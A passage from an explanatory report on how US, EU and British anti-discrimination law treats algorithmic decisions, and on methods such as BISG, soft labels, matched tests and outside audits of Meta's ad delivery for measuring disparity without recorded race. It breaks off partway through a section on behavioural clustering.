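| Employment | Yes, under Title VII; separate statutes cover age and disability | EEOC has dropped such cases | California, Illinois, New Jersey |
| Housing | Yes, under the Fair Housing Act | Housing department has proposed removing its rule | California, New Jersey |
| Credit | Yes for mortgages, under the Fair Housing Act; disputed for other loans | Consumer finance bureau has removed the claim from its rule | New Jersey |
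| Insurance | Sometimes for home insurance; generally not for car or life insurance | Mostly left to the states | Colorado |
| Education | Not for race or national origin under Title VI | Justice Department has repealed its own impact rules | Illinois, against public bodies |

### The federal retreat

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs agencies to stop using disparate impact as far as they can. The order also directs them to reconsider pending cases and to explore whether federal law could override state protections (Banks, Charles and colleagues, 2026, *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*). The Congressional Research Service reported in July 2025 that agencies had also taken down guidance warning landlords, lenders and employers about liability for their software's disparate impacts.

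In September 2025 the EEOC told its staff to close the disparate impact charges they were still investigating. Workers have to file a charge with the EEOC before they can sue under Title VII, and when the agency closes a charge it issues a notice that allows them to sue. Workers whose charges were closed can therefore still go to court, but they no longer have an investigator who can demand the employer's records at no cost to them.

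On 30 June 2026 the EEOC also rescinded guidance on voluntary affirmative action that was almost forty years old. In July it proposed to end the annual reports in which larger employers count their workers by race, sex and type of job (EEOC, 2026). The plaintiffs in *Mobley* had obtained Workday's reports on its own workforce, and ending the reports could deprive future plaintiffs of one of their few sources of data. On 28 October the EEOC rescinded its 2012 guidance on employers' use of arrest and conviction records.

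The EEOC also plans to withdraw its interpretation of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the 1978 document that contains the four-fifths rule. Its agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. The withdrawal would not change how other agencies interpret the guidelines, though the Office of Personnel Management has already removed them from its federal hiring regulations.

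In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices and helps enforce the credit statute, abandoned disparate impact cases in every field. Its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims* also criticizes BISG estimates of race as unreliable for minorities. The statement does not override other federal, state or local laws.

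### The opinion of 9 June 2026

The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, whether Title VII's disparate impact provisions are constitutional as the EEOC interprets them. The office's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concludes that they are not.

The lawyers argue that nearly every hiring method disadvantages some group, so an employer who fears a lawsuit has a reason to adjust its methods to balance the results by race. The Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, and they think it also forbids the government to push private employers to do so. Their main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court ruled that New Haven had unlawfully discriminated by discarding the results of a firefighter promotion exam after white candidates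 did better than others. The lawyers also consider a neutral change to be intentional discrimination if the employer makes it to alter the racial balance. A pending Supreme Court case about school admissions may bear on that question.

The Office reinterprets Title VII rather than declaring it void. Under its reading, a disparity counts only as evidence that the employer probably discriminated on purpose, which changes all three steps of the claim.

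The biggest change is to business necessity, which would require an employer to show only that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. The Office presumes that aptitude tests, SAT scores, background checks and high-school graduation requirements are job-related, and would impose liability only for practices with no plausible link to the job. Duke Power lost *Griggs* over two of these, its aptitude tests and its high-school graduation requirement. The Office says that case involved a serious risk of intentional discrimination, because the company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a test on the day Title VII took effect. But the company lost despite a finding that it had no discriminatory intent.

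Almost any trained hiring model would meet this standard, even one that learned from supervisors' biased ratings.

The plaintiff would also have to allege, from her first complaint onwards, specific facts showing that the practice caused the disparity. A court could still treat a whole model as the practice, as Kim and Eisler propose. But rejected applicants rarely have figures for each group before they sue, so many would struggle to allege such facts.

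Finally, the plaintiff would have to prove that another practice would reduce the disparity and serve the employer equally well, including on cost. The employer wins if the alternative's cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable. The Office reasons that rejecting an improvement with no drawbacks suggests a racial motive, while rejecting a costly one does not. A plaintiff could in principle meet this test by pointing to a second hiring model that is equally accurate and has less adverse impact. In practice, the employer would point to the expense of finding, checking and installing that model. An estimate that a better model must exist, without identifying one, would almost certainly fail.

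The opinion does not cover age discrimination, including the age claim in *Mobley*, because the Constitution gives less protection against unequal treatment by age than by race. The Office also accepts that plaintiffs may use statistics to help prove intentional discrimination.

### Whom the opinion binds, and how its critics replied

The opinion binds only the EEOC, which asked for it, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, though OPM cited it when changing its hiring rules. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) says the opinion does not amend Title VII or bind any court. Judges may find its arguments persuasive, but they must follow the statute and the Supreme Court's decisions.

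Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the memo complicates employers' decisions about whether to keep checking for unintentional bias. Employers that check a model for racial gaps and then change it might be accused of making decisions based on race, but if they stop checking, they might lose private suits they could have avoided.

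Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, who both once chaired the EEOC, joined other former leaders of the agency in publishing a rebuttal on 1 July. As Husch Blackwell summarises it, they point out that since 1964 Title VII has forbidden practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, which is language about effects. They object that the Office relies heavily on Justice Antonin Scalia's separate opinion in *Ricci*, which no other justice joined, and has no evidence that the established interpretation makes employers favour one race. They also fear that employers will use AI screening tools without checking whether the tools measure anything relevant to the job.

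*A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) gives an example that doesn't involve AI. In 2021 the EEOC obtained a settlement for women whom a trucking company had refused to hire as drivers because of a test. The company had no evidence that the test was related to the job, and many of the women had already done such work successfully. Under the Office's standard, the company might have won just by arguing that the test was plausibly useful.

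The former officials have the better argument on the statutory text. The 1991 Act makes the employer prove business necessity, and a presumption in the employer's favour largely cancels that burden. It is harder to predict how the constitutional question will be resolved, because of a Supreme Court decision issued six weeks before the opinion.

### *Louisiana v. Callais*

*Callais* was about voting. Louisiana had one majority-Black congressional district, and lower courts concluded that this probably diluted Black votes in violation of section 2 of the Voting Rights Act. The state drew a second such district, and a group of non-Black voters sued. In April 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that section 2 did not justify drawing the district by race. Congress had amended section 2 in 1982 so that plaintiffs could win by proving discriminatory results, but the Court held that the section imposes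 liability only when the circumstances support a strong inference of intentional discrimination. Justice Elena Kagan, in dissent, accused the majority of turning an effects test into a purpose test.

The Office of Legal Counsel argues that because the Court narrowed one statute about effects in *Callais* to avoid a conflict with the Constitution, Title VII should be narrowed in the same way. Its demand for an equally effective alternative also draws on *Callais*, which requires challengers to produce a map that meets the state's legitimate goals just as well. Burrows replies that *Callais* concerned a state that deliberately drew a district by race, whereas Title VII's impact provisions protect workers of every race and forbid only unjustified barriers.

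Banks and colleagues are less confident than Burrows that the distinction will hold. They agree that *Callais* leaves Title VII and the Fair Housing Act in place, and they think the Court would be wrong to extend it. But they regard section 2 as perhaps the clearest instruction Congress has given to consider racial effects, so statutes with weaker foundations may fare no better. They also note that five weeks after *Callais*, a majority of the justices referred for the first time to "our colorblind Constitution".

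There are two good reasons to treat Title VII differently. An employer can often comply by dropping a useless test, without sorting anyone by race, whereas a state that sets out to draw a majority-Black district has to sort voters by race. The 1991 Act also specifies what each side must prove, so the Court would have to override more explicit text than it did in *Callais*. Plaintiffs can rely on the established rules today, but neither reason guarantees that those rules will still apply if a case filed in 2026 reaches the Supreme Court.

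### Credit, housing and insurance

The law is least settled for credit. From 1977, the regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act said that Congress intended an "effects test", according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed that language in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. The rule also says that the Act does not allow disparate impact claims. The National Fair Housing Alliance (2026) and three other organisations sued in May to stop it.

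On 12 June the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel agreed with the CFPB in *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026). It points out that Title VII forbids employers to "otherwise adversely affect" workers and the Fair Housing Act forbids landlords to "otherwise make unavailable" a home, but the credit statute has no similar phrase about results. This argument is stronger than the one about Title VII, because Congress never wrote disparate impact into the credit statute.

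One weak point is that the Supreme Court has allowed disparate impact claims under the part of the Fair Housing Act that covers mortgage lending, which has no such phrase either. The Office responds that the Court read that part together with a neighbouring one that does. No federal appeals court has squarely decided whether the credit statute allows disparate impact claims. Three have assumed for the sake of argument that it does, and some trial courts treat a 1982 decision by a fourth as establishing it. The Office also accepts that a lender who picks a neutral variable because he believes it tracks a protected trait discriminates intentionally.

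If a blind model is used to refuse someone a car loan, her claim may therefore depend on which court hears it. Her position would be stronger if the loan were a mortgage, because she could use the Fair Housing Act.

Even in housing, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed in January 2026 to remove its disparate impact rule and leave the subject to the courts (HUD, 2026). Nixon Peabody's *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026) explains that removing the rule would not abolish the claim, because the Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* that the Fair Housing Act itself allows it. Tenants and borrowers can also sue without complaining to HUD first. Without the rule, they would lose a written standard for proving the claim, and courts might develop different standards.

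Insurers have opposed that rule from the start. Two of their trade groups challenged it in court soon after HUD adopted it in 2013, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *HUD proposes to remove its Fair Housing Act disparate impact rule* (2026). The State Farm case shows that the Fair Housing Act can apply to home insurance. But no general federal statute gives car or life insurance customers a comparable claim based on race, so they depend on state law.

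### Schools and *Alexander v. Sandoval*

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bans discrimination based on race or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, including public schools and most universities. Federal agencies' regulations under it also prohibited unintentional disparate impact. Martha Sandoval relied on one of these regulations when she sued Alabama for offering its driving test only in English.

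In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled five to four against Sandoval. Private people may sue to enforce Title VI's own ban, but that ban covers only intentional discrimination. The regulations went further, and Congress had not given private people a right to enforce them. Only the agencies could do so, for example by threatening to cut off funds.

Since then, students have had to rely on the government to enforce disparate impact rules. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed the impact provisions in its own Title VI regulations. Other agencies have their own provisions, but the executive order directs them to stop enforcing those too. If a university's admissions model unintentionally rejects Black applicants at twice the rate of white applicants, a rejected applicant has no disparate impact claim under Title VI. She has no constitutional claim either, because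 *Washington v. Davis* requires proof of discriminatory intent.

Some states fill this gap. The Illinois Civil Rights Act of 2003, for example, lets people sue state and local public bodies over methods that have the effect of discriminating by race, colour, national origin or gender.

### Private suits and state law

Now that the agencies have withdrawn, enforcement depends on private suits such as *Mobley*. Banks and colleagues also cite a suit that 26 anonymous plaintiffs filed against Meta in July 2026, one of several over employers' use of AI. Such suits can be hard to finance because Title VII allows damages for intentional discrimination but not for disparate impact. A plaintiff who proves disparate impact can obtain a court order and back pay, but the back pay may not cover the cost of statistical experts unless many applicants join the suit.

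State laws apply whatever the federal agencies do, but they differ in scope and in who can enforce them.

- **California.** The state's employment statute allows private disparate impact suits, and its regulations apply that law to automated decisions. The June 2026 ruling in *Mobley* suggests that it can also reach vendors based in the state.
- **New Jersey.** The state's civil rights agency adopted detailed disparate impact rules in December 2025. They cover employment, housing, credit and other fields, and people can sue under the underlying statute.
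- **Illinois.** Workers can complain to a state agency about a breach of the state's 2026 ban on discriminatory AI in employment, and then go to court.
- **Colorado.** A 2021 statute restricts insurers' use of outside data and predictive models that correlate with a protected trait and produce a disproportionately negative outcome, beyond what the insurance risk explains. The insurance commissioner enforces it. Legislators also passed a broader AI law in 2024 but postponed it before it took effect, and it left enforcement to the attorney general.

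The executive order calls for looking for ways to override such laws, but this would be difficult in employment because Title VII expressly preserves state discrimination law unless that law requires or permits something Title VII forbids. The federal government would probably have to argue that state disparate impact law pushes employers into racial preferences. The Office of Legal Counsel makes the same disputed argument about federal law.

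### Indirect discrimination in the EU and Britain

European legislation defines indirect discrimination by its effect, so a claimant need not prove intent. The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 covers an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice that would put people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage. The defendant can justify the measure only by showing that it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The directive applies to work, education, housing and other goods and services, so it covers all five fields in the table. EU protection for other traits is narrower. The directive on age, disability, religion and sexual orientation applies only to work, though member states can go further.

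Britain's Equality Act 2010 uses a similar test for most protected traits across work, housing, services and education, with some exceptions, such as age in financial services. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), civil servants challenged an assessment required for promotion. Minority candidates passed at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, and nobody knew why. The Supreme Court held that the claimants did not have to explain the gap. They had to show only that the assessment put their group at a disadvantage and that they had suffered it too. A person rejected by a model that never sees protected traits could rely on the same reasoning without identifying a proxy.

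The defence is also harder to establish than in the United States. A British or EU lender has to show that its model is a proportionate way to predict repayment. This usually requires the lender to address less harmful alternatives, whereas in the United States the plaintiff has to prove that a suitable alternative exists. Intent can still affect the remedy in Britain, where an employment tribunal has to consider other orders before awarding compensation for unintentional indirect discrimination.

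European claimants have the same difficulty getting evidence as Americans. In *Meister* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected job applicant had no right to see the file of the person the employer hired. It added that an employer's refusal to disclose any information could count against the employer in a national court. This is of limited help when an employer has no figures to disclose because it never recorded its applicants' ethnicity.

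## How can disparity be measured when nobody recorded race or sex?

An employer that never recorded its applicants' race cannot calculate an adverse impact ratio by race, and neither can anyone who sues it. Auditors usually estimate race from names and addresses. They can also survey a sample of people, submit matched applications, or observe a system's results from outside.

### Why the labels are missing

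US lenders often lack these records because Regulation B, an anti-discrimination rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally forbids them to ask about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. The FDIC's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)*, a guide for bank examiners, lists exceptions, such as when a court or an enforcement agency demands the information. Mortgages are the main exception because another federal statute requires mortgage lenders to collect and report applicants' race and ethnicity, but car lenders and credit card issuers usually cannot ask.

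The Federal Reserve (2003), which then wrote Regulation B, added an exception for a "privileged self-test". A lender may collect the data to check its own compliance, and it can keep the results from regulators and plaintiffs if it corrects any likely violation it finds. This helps a careful lender measure its disparities but gives a rejected applicant no evidence.

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation bans the use of data on racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation unless a specific exception applies. Sex and age are not on that list, so firms can record them under the ordinary rules. Estimating ethnicity probably does not avoid the ban, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that data that indirectly reveal a sensitive trait get the same protection.

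The EU's AI Act of 2024 created an exception for audits. Article 10(5) let developers of high-risk systems, including those for hiring and credit scoring, use sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced that provision with a wider one, Article 4a, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Article 4a also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, as well as other AI systems whose bias could endanger people, harm their fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

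The European Commission had proposed a looser test that required the processing only to be "necessary". Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the Parliament and the Council both insisted on "strictly necessary". The National Law Review reported that the EU's data protection authorities had recommended the same in January.

Under the text that the European Union adopted, a firm may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. It must not share the data with other parties, and it must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. These conditions protect privacy but make later challenges harder. An outside auditor may have no access to the records, and the firm may have deleted them by the time a rejected applicant sues. From December 2027, developers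 of high-risk hiring and credit systems must check for bias, but Article 4a does not require anyone else to do so.

Many firms would avoid collecting data on race or sex even if the law allowed it. If a lender recorded applicants' race, a plaintiff can more easily allege that the lender used it, and any disparity the lender measures may become evidence against the lender. Customers may also refuse to answer, or suspect that their answers will affect the decision.

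### Estimating race from a name and an address

Sharma notes that lenders usually fill the gap with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), or with a version that adds first names. BISG starts from a US census table that gives the racial make-up of the people with each surname. It then uses Bayes' rule to adjust those shares for where the person lives:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) P(g | r′)

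Here r is a racial group, s is the surname and g is the neighbourhood. P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, and P(g | r) is the share of the whole group that lives in that neighbourhood. The sum covers every group, so the results add up to 100%.

The table below works through the calculation for one woman, using invented round numbers.

| | White | Black | Other |
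|---|---|---|---|
| People with her surname | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| Residents of her neighbourhood | 3,000 | 1,200 | 800 |
| National population of the group | 200 million | 40 million | 80 million |
| Residents per million of the group | 15 | 30 | 10 |
| Surname share × residents per million | 7.5 | 13.5 | 0.5 |
| Estimated probability | 35% | 63% | 2% |

The last row shows each product divided by their total, 21.5. Together, her surname and neighbourhood make it most likely that she is Black, even though white people are the largest group both among people with her surname and among her neighbours. This is because Black people make up only an eighth of this imaginary country, but 45% of the people with her surname and 24% of her neighbourhood, so each fact raises the probability that she is Black.

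The formula assumes that surname and place of residence are independent within a racial group, which is not quite true because relatives who share a surname often live near one another. BISG also depends on a census table of surnames by race, which many countries do not have. Analysts can often infer sex from a first name, but they have no comparable method for disability.

The US government has relied on these estimates in large cases. In 2013 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Justice Department ordered Ally, a car lender, to pay customers $80 million over discriminatory loan pricing. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* describes the controversy over whether estimated race could support such penalties. Republican staff of a House committee called the Bureau's methods "junk science".

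### One set of estimates, several possible gaps

An auditor can use the probabilities to give each person a hard label, the most likely group, and treat that label as fact. Or she can weight each person by the probabilities, so that the woman in the example counts as 0.63 of a Black applicant and 0.35 of a white one.

Suppose a new lender in the two-district city approves 400 of the 500 applicants in district 1 and 100 of the 500 in district 2. The auditor knows each applicant's district and result, and she knows from the census that group A makes up 80% of district 1 and 20% of district 2. With hard labels, everyone in district 1 counts as group A and everyone in district 2 as group B, so the approval rates are 80% and 20%, a gap of 60 percentage points. With weighting, group A's rate is (0.8 × 400 + 0.2 × 100) / 500, or 68%, and group B's is 32%, a gap of 36 points.

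The true gap depends on what happens within each district, which the auditor cannot see. If the lender approves both groups at the same rate within each district, the true gap is 36 points, which weighting estimates correctly and hard labels overstate. But the district totals would be the same if the lender had approved everyone in group A and nobody in group B. The true gap would then be 100 points, and both methods would understate it.

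Chen, Kallus and colleagues showed in *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2019) that the error in the weighted estimate depends only on whether group and outcome are related among people with the same probability of belonging to a group. If the advantaged group also does better among those people, weighting understates the gap. Hard labels add other errors, which tend to exaggerate the gap when the advantaged group is concentrated in places where everyone does well, because people there get the advantaged group's label whatever their race. On real mortgage applications, Chen and colleagues found that hard labels generally overstated the racial gap and weighting tended to understate it.

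The overstatement also varied greatly with the probability threshold used to label people. Some auditors label only people above a threshold, such as 80%, and leave out the rest. A higher threshold makes the labels more accurate, but it keeps mainly people from segregated neighbourhoods, whose results may be unusual. An auditor could therefore make a lender look better or worse by moving the threshold, without misreporting any figure.

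Kallus, Mao and Zhou argue in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2022) that an auditor in this position should report a range. One data set gives results by district and another gives race by district, but neither gives race and result for the same person. The auditor can still rule out some combinations. In the example, the gap is smallest if the lender approved all 100 members of group B in district 1 and gave all 100 approvals in district 2 to group B. Group A's approval rate would then be 60% and group B's 40%, a gap of 20 points. The largest possible gap is 100 points, so the true gap is between 20 and 100 points.

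Even a range that wide can be legally useful, because the adverse impact ratio at its most favourable end is 0.40/0.60, or 0.67, which still fails the four-fifths rule. In other cases the range is too wide to show which group was favoured. If the lender had approved half the applicants in each district, the gap could be anything from 40 points in favour of group A to 40 points in favour of group B. Better estimates of group membership narrow the range. If one district were 98% group A and the other 98% group B, the gap could be at most 4 points in either direction.

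### Testing estimated race on insurance premiums

*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* compared estimated race with self-reported race for about 1.85 million North Carolina voters, whose registration records include their race. The researchers estimated each voter's race from first name, surname and address, and treated the most likely group as their race. They then assigned each voter the average car insurance premium quoted for their age, sex and ZIP code. All quotes were for a 2017 Honda Accord and a driver with a clean record and good credit.

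Of the voters labelled white, 86% were white, and of those labelled Black, 74% were Black. But only 65% of Black voters were labelled Black, and 32% were labelled white.

The table shows how much more each group would pay per month than white voters.

| Group | Self-reported race | Expected from mislabelling alone | Estimated race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
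| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Other | $2.53 | $1.33 | $2.93 |

The middle column shows the effect of labels that mix the groups together. The researchers gave every voter the average premium of their true group, then sorted the voters by estimated race. White people made up 22% of the voters labelled Black, which lowers that group's average, and Black people made up 11% of those labelled white, which raises theirs. As a result, the gap between Black and white voters shrinks by about a third. In general, each estimated group's average is a mixture of the averages of the true groups within it, and where white people are the majority, they pull the minority groups' figures towards their own.

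With actual premiums, however, estimated race exaggerated the gap for Black voters by 29%. The method uses the address, so it was more likely to label people Black in heavily Black ZIP codes, whatever their race. For every 100 Black voters a ZIP code had beyond the state average, the number of Black labels rose by about 22 relative to the true number. Premiums also differed between those ZIP codes and others, so the labelling errors were related to price. That link remained after the researchers adjusted for each area's racial make-up, income, poverty and unemployment.

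Estimated race could therefore hide part of a real gap, as it did for Asian voters, or enlarge one, as it did for Black voters. If the true gap is close to zero, the same errors could create a false one. Adjusting for age, sex and local economic conditions improved the estimates for some groups but not others. The estimated gaps for Asian and Hispanic voters were then within six cents of the true ones, but the estimated gap for Black voters was still 31% too large.

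The design probably tends to overstate disparity. Two voters of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code always get the same premium, so nearly all the racial differences in premiums come from where people live. A lender that treated Black applicants worse than their white neighbours could instead look fairer than it was, as in the two-district city.

### Testing hard and soft labels against recorded race

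*Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (Kurbucz, 2026) compares hard labels with a different use of probabilities that is also called "soft labels". The auditor regresses the outcome on each person's probability of belonging to the group. In the two-district example, the approval rate rises from 20% to 80% as the probability of being in group A rises from 20% to 80%. Extending that line gives an approval rate of 0% for people who are certainly not in group A and 100% for people who certainly are. The gap is 100 points, compared with 36 points from weighting the same figures.

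The regression is right if the clues used to estimate the probability are related to the outcome only through race. Weighting is right under nearly the opposite condition, that race is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same clues. An auditor cannot tell which condition holds from data on unlabelled applicants, so if she reports only that she used soft labels, she leaves out the most important assumption.

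Kurbucz tested the regression on 1994 census income data for 30,162 people. The data include race, but Kurbucz hid it and estimated it from occupation, type of employer, family relationship, region of birth and investment income. The outcome was whether a person had a high income, after adjusting for age, education and sex. With four racial groups there are three gaps to estimate, which Kurbucz combined into three separate comparisons, ordered by how well the variables used to estimate race could distinguish the groups.

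| Comparison | Using recorded race | Soft labels | Share of the soft-label signal that hard labels keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups hardest to distinguish | −0.079 | −0.584 | 46% |
| Intermediate | −0.065 | −0.472 | 72% |
| Groups easiest to distinguish | 0.028 | 0.034 | 90% |

Soft labels produced an income gap that was about right in one comparison and roughly seven times too large in the other two. The error came from the clues used to predict race. Occupation helps predict race, but it also affects income directly, and the regression attributed much of that effect to race. Hard labels would have shrunk the estimates by different amounts in different comparisons without removing the cause of the error. An auditor who had only the probabilities would have reported large racial gaps in income that the recorded data do not support.

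Soft labels did much better when the proxy was a surname. Kurbucz estimated the race of 464,700 registered voters in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, from surname alone and compared how often each group voted in general elections from 2016 to 2024. The figures below are differences from white voters in the same precinct, in standard deviations.

| Group | Self-reported race | Soft labels | Hard labels |
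|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −0.076 | −0.011 | −0.040 |
| Hispanic | −0.551 | −0.520 | −0.454 |
| Asian | −0.525 | −0.524 | −0.428 |

Soft labels nearly matched the two large gaps, while hard labels understated them by about a fifth. A surname has little to do with voting once race and precinct are known, so the regression's condition roughly held. But soft labels missed most of the small gap for Black voters, where hard labels came closer. Many Black and white Americans share surnames, and the national surname table did not fit the county exactly.

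Hard labels can also make a wrong answer look precise. In simulations with 8,000 people, Kurbucz calculated 95% confidence intervals, which should contain the true value 95 times in 100. The intervals based on soft labels did, but those based on each person's most likely group were 39% narrower and contained the true value only 1% of the time. The simulated data satisfied the regression's assumptions, so this result shows how much worse hard labels do when soft labels would have worked.

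The voting result may not carry over to an audit of a lender. BISG includes the address, and a lender's decisions often depend on things that vary by address, so the regression's condition is likely to fail. Kurbucz avoided this by leaving address out of the estimate and comparing people within precincts. But an auditor who compared only people in the same district would find no disparity at a lender that redlined, because such a lender treats neighbours alike.

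### Asking a sample of people

An auditor can ask some applicants for their race and sex instead of estimating them. If enough applicants answer, the survey measures the actual disparity, including any that comes from where people live. A survey also works for traits such as disability that names and addresses do not reveal.

People who answer a survey may differ from those who do not. In the hiring example, the tool advanced 50% of white applicants and 35% of Black applicants. Suppose 40% of the successful applicants in both groups answer a later survey, but only 20% of rejected white applicants and 10% of rejected Black applicants do. Among those who answer, the success rates are 67% and 68%, so the disparity does not appear in the survey. Asking applicants before the decision, and keeping their answers from whoever makes it, reduces this problem. Measuring disparity for a small group also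 requires a large survey. If a group makes up 5% of applicants, 400 answers will include only about 20 of its members, too few to distinguish a real gap from chance.

A survey can also help correct estimates for people outside it, but it fixes only some errors. Kurbucz used recorded race for half of the census sample to adjust the race probabilities for the other half, and the results barely changed because the probabilities were already accurate. The error came from the direct link between occupation and income, which more accurate probabilities do not remove.

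### Matched applications

In a matched test, researchers send in invented applications that differ only in a signal of race, usually the name, so any consistent difference in the results must come from that signal. They don't need records of anyone's race because they assign the names themselves. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 such applications to 108 large companies. Applications with distinctively Black names were 2.1 percentage points less likely to get a response than those with distinctively white names, and the gap varied widely between companies.

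Matched-pair testing provides good evidence of disparate treatment but poor evidence of disparate impact. Matching makes the two applicants equal in everything except the signal, which removes the differences that usually cause a blind model's disparities. In the two-district city, the lender that accepted only district 1 would pass such a test because both applicants in a pair would have the same district. If the tester varied the district instead, she would learn that district matters but would still need to know where each group lives to calculate the disparity. A test that changes only the name is weaker still if the software removes names before the model receives the application.

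### Measuring from outside, and Meta's advertisements

An outside party can sometimes collect the labels for a firm. Airbnb has an outside contractor judge guests' perceived race from their names and photographs. It reported in 2022 that guests perceived as white succeeded in 94.1% of booking attempts, and guests perceived as Black in 91.4%. Perceived race is the right measure if the concern is how hosts react to a photograph, but it may differ from how guests describe themselves. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* cites British government work on a similar idea, in which a trusted intermediary holds the demographic data and tests the results without telling the firm anyone's race.

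Researchers can also measure a system without the firm's help. In *Discrimination Through Optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues bought job ads on Facebook and aimed them all at the same audience. Ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 72% white and 90% male, while those for taxi jobs reached one that was 75% Black. Facebook did not report viewers' race, but it did report their region. The researchers therefore used North Carolina's voter records to build audiences with white voters from some regions and Black voters from others, so that a viewer's region revealed their race. They repeated the tests with the regions swapped to rule out an effect of region itself.

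In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta, Facebook's owner, over the delivery of housing advertisements, and the two sides settled at once. Meta paid a penalty of about $115,000 and agreed to build what became the Variance Reduction System. It introduced the system for housing advertisements in January 2023 and later extended it to job and credit advertisements.

Once enough people have seen an advertisement, the system compares the mix of viewers by sex and estimated race with the mix of everyone the advertiser's settings made eligible to see it. Meta estimates race with BISG and adds random noise to the totals to protect privacy. If the two mixes differ, the system changes the advertisement's bids in the automated auctions that determine which advertisements each user sees, then measures again. By the end of 2023, the difference had to be 10% or less for 91.7% of covered housing advertisements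 when measured by sex, and for 81.0% when measured by estimated race.

Imana, Shen and colleagues tested the system with real advertisements in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), using only the tools available to any advertiser. They found that it reduced the differences between groups but raised the cost of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people. They designed an alternative that reached more people in every group at a lower cost, which suggests the extra expense was avoidable.

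They also criticised the settlement for counting how many times an advertisement appears, not how many people see it. If 100 white users each saw an advertisement once and 20 Black users each saw it five times, the two groups would look equal. Meta could also meet the targets by showing housing advertisements to fewer people in the favoured group, without showing them to anyone new. Because the racial target relies on BISG to estimate race, errors in those estimates carry over into the measure of compliance.

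The settlement did not cover every kind of opportunity. In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024), Imana, Korolova and Heidemann found that Meta showed ads for some for-profit colleges to relatively more Black users than comparable ads for public universities. Outside testers can find such gaps where neither the firm nor a regulator is looking, but they need a way to buy or submit something and see the result. An applicant rejected by a lender's private model has no comparable way to test it.

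### Why the audit needs proxies too

Except when people state their own race, all these methods use a proxy for it. BISG uses a surname and an address, a matched test uses a name, and Ali and colleagues used a region. A lender that added BISG estimates to its lending model would defeat the purpose of keeping the model blind, but it may need the same estimates to learn whether the blind model rejects one race more often than another. An audit uses the estimates to measure decisions rather than make them, although Meta's system does both, using estimated race to change who sees an advertisement.

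The audit also depends on the same patterns that make blindness ineffective. An auditor who has only names and addresses can estimate race fairly well in a segregated city, where a blind model can also infer it from addresses, but much less well in an integrated one. The model may still be able to infer race there from purchases and browsing records.

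## What are behavioural clusters, and does balancing training data by them reduce bias?

Measuring a gap between groups requires demographic records, and so do the usual ways of narrowing it. A developer whose model makes more mistakes about women can give women's examples extra weight in training, but only if the data identify women. Behavioural balancing instead gives extra weight to small behavioural clusters. Most of the evidence for it comes from education, where schools use models to find struggling students in time to help them.

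### From activity logs to extra copies

Behavioural clustering starts with a log of individual actions, such as student 10 playing video 32 on a course website at 12:06 on 5 March. The developer condenses thousands of these entries into features that describe each person, such as weekly hours of study or the share of work left until just before the deadline. A clustering algorithm then groups people with similar features.

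One common clustering algorithm is k-means. Suppose six students left 5%, 10%, 15%, 70%, 80% and 90% of their work until the last two days, and the developer asks for two clusters. The algorithm starts with a rough guess for the centre of each cluster, say 10% and 15%, and assigns each student to the nearer one. The first cluster gets the students at 5% and 10%, and the second gets the other four. The algorithm then moves each centre to the average of its members, which gives 7.5% and about 64%. The student at 15% is now nearer to the first centre and switches clusters. The averages become 10% and 80%, nobody else switches, and the algorithm stops. It can run without data on sex or race, but the developer has to choose the features and usually the number of clusters.

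The developer then compares the clusters' sizes, repeats examples from the smaller ones, and trains the model as usual. Suppose a course has 100 past students, of whom 80 studied regularly and 20 worked at the last minute.

| | Regular cluster | Last-minute cluster |
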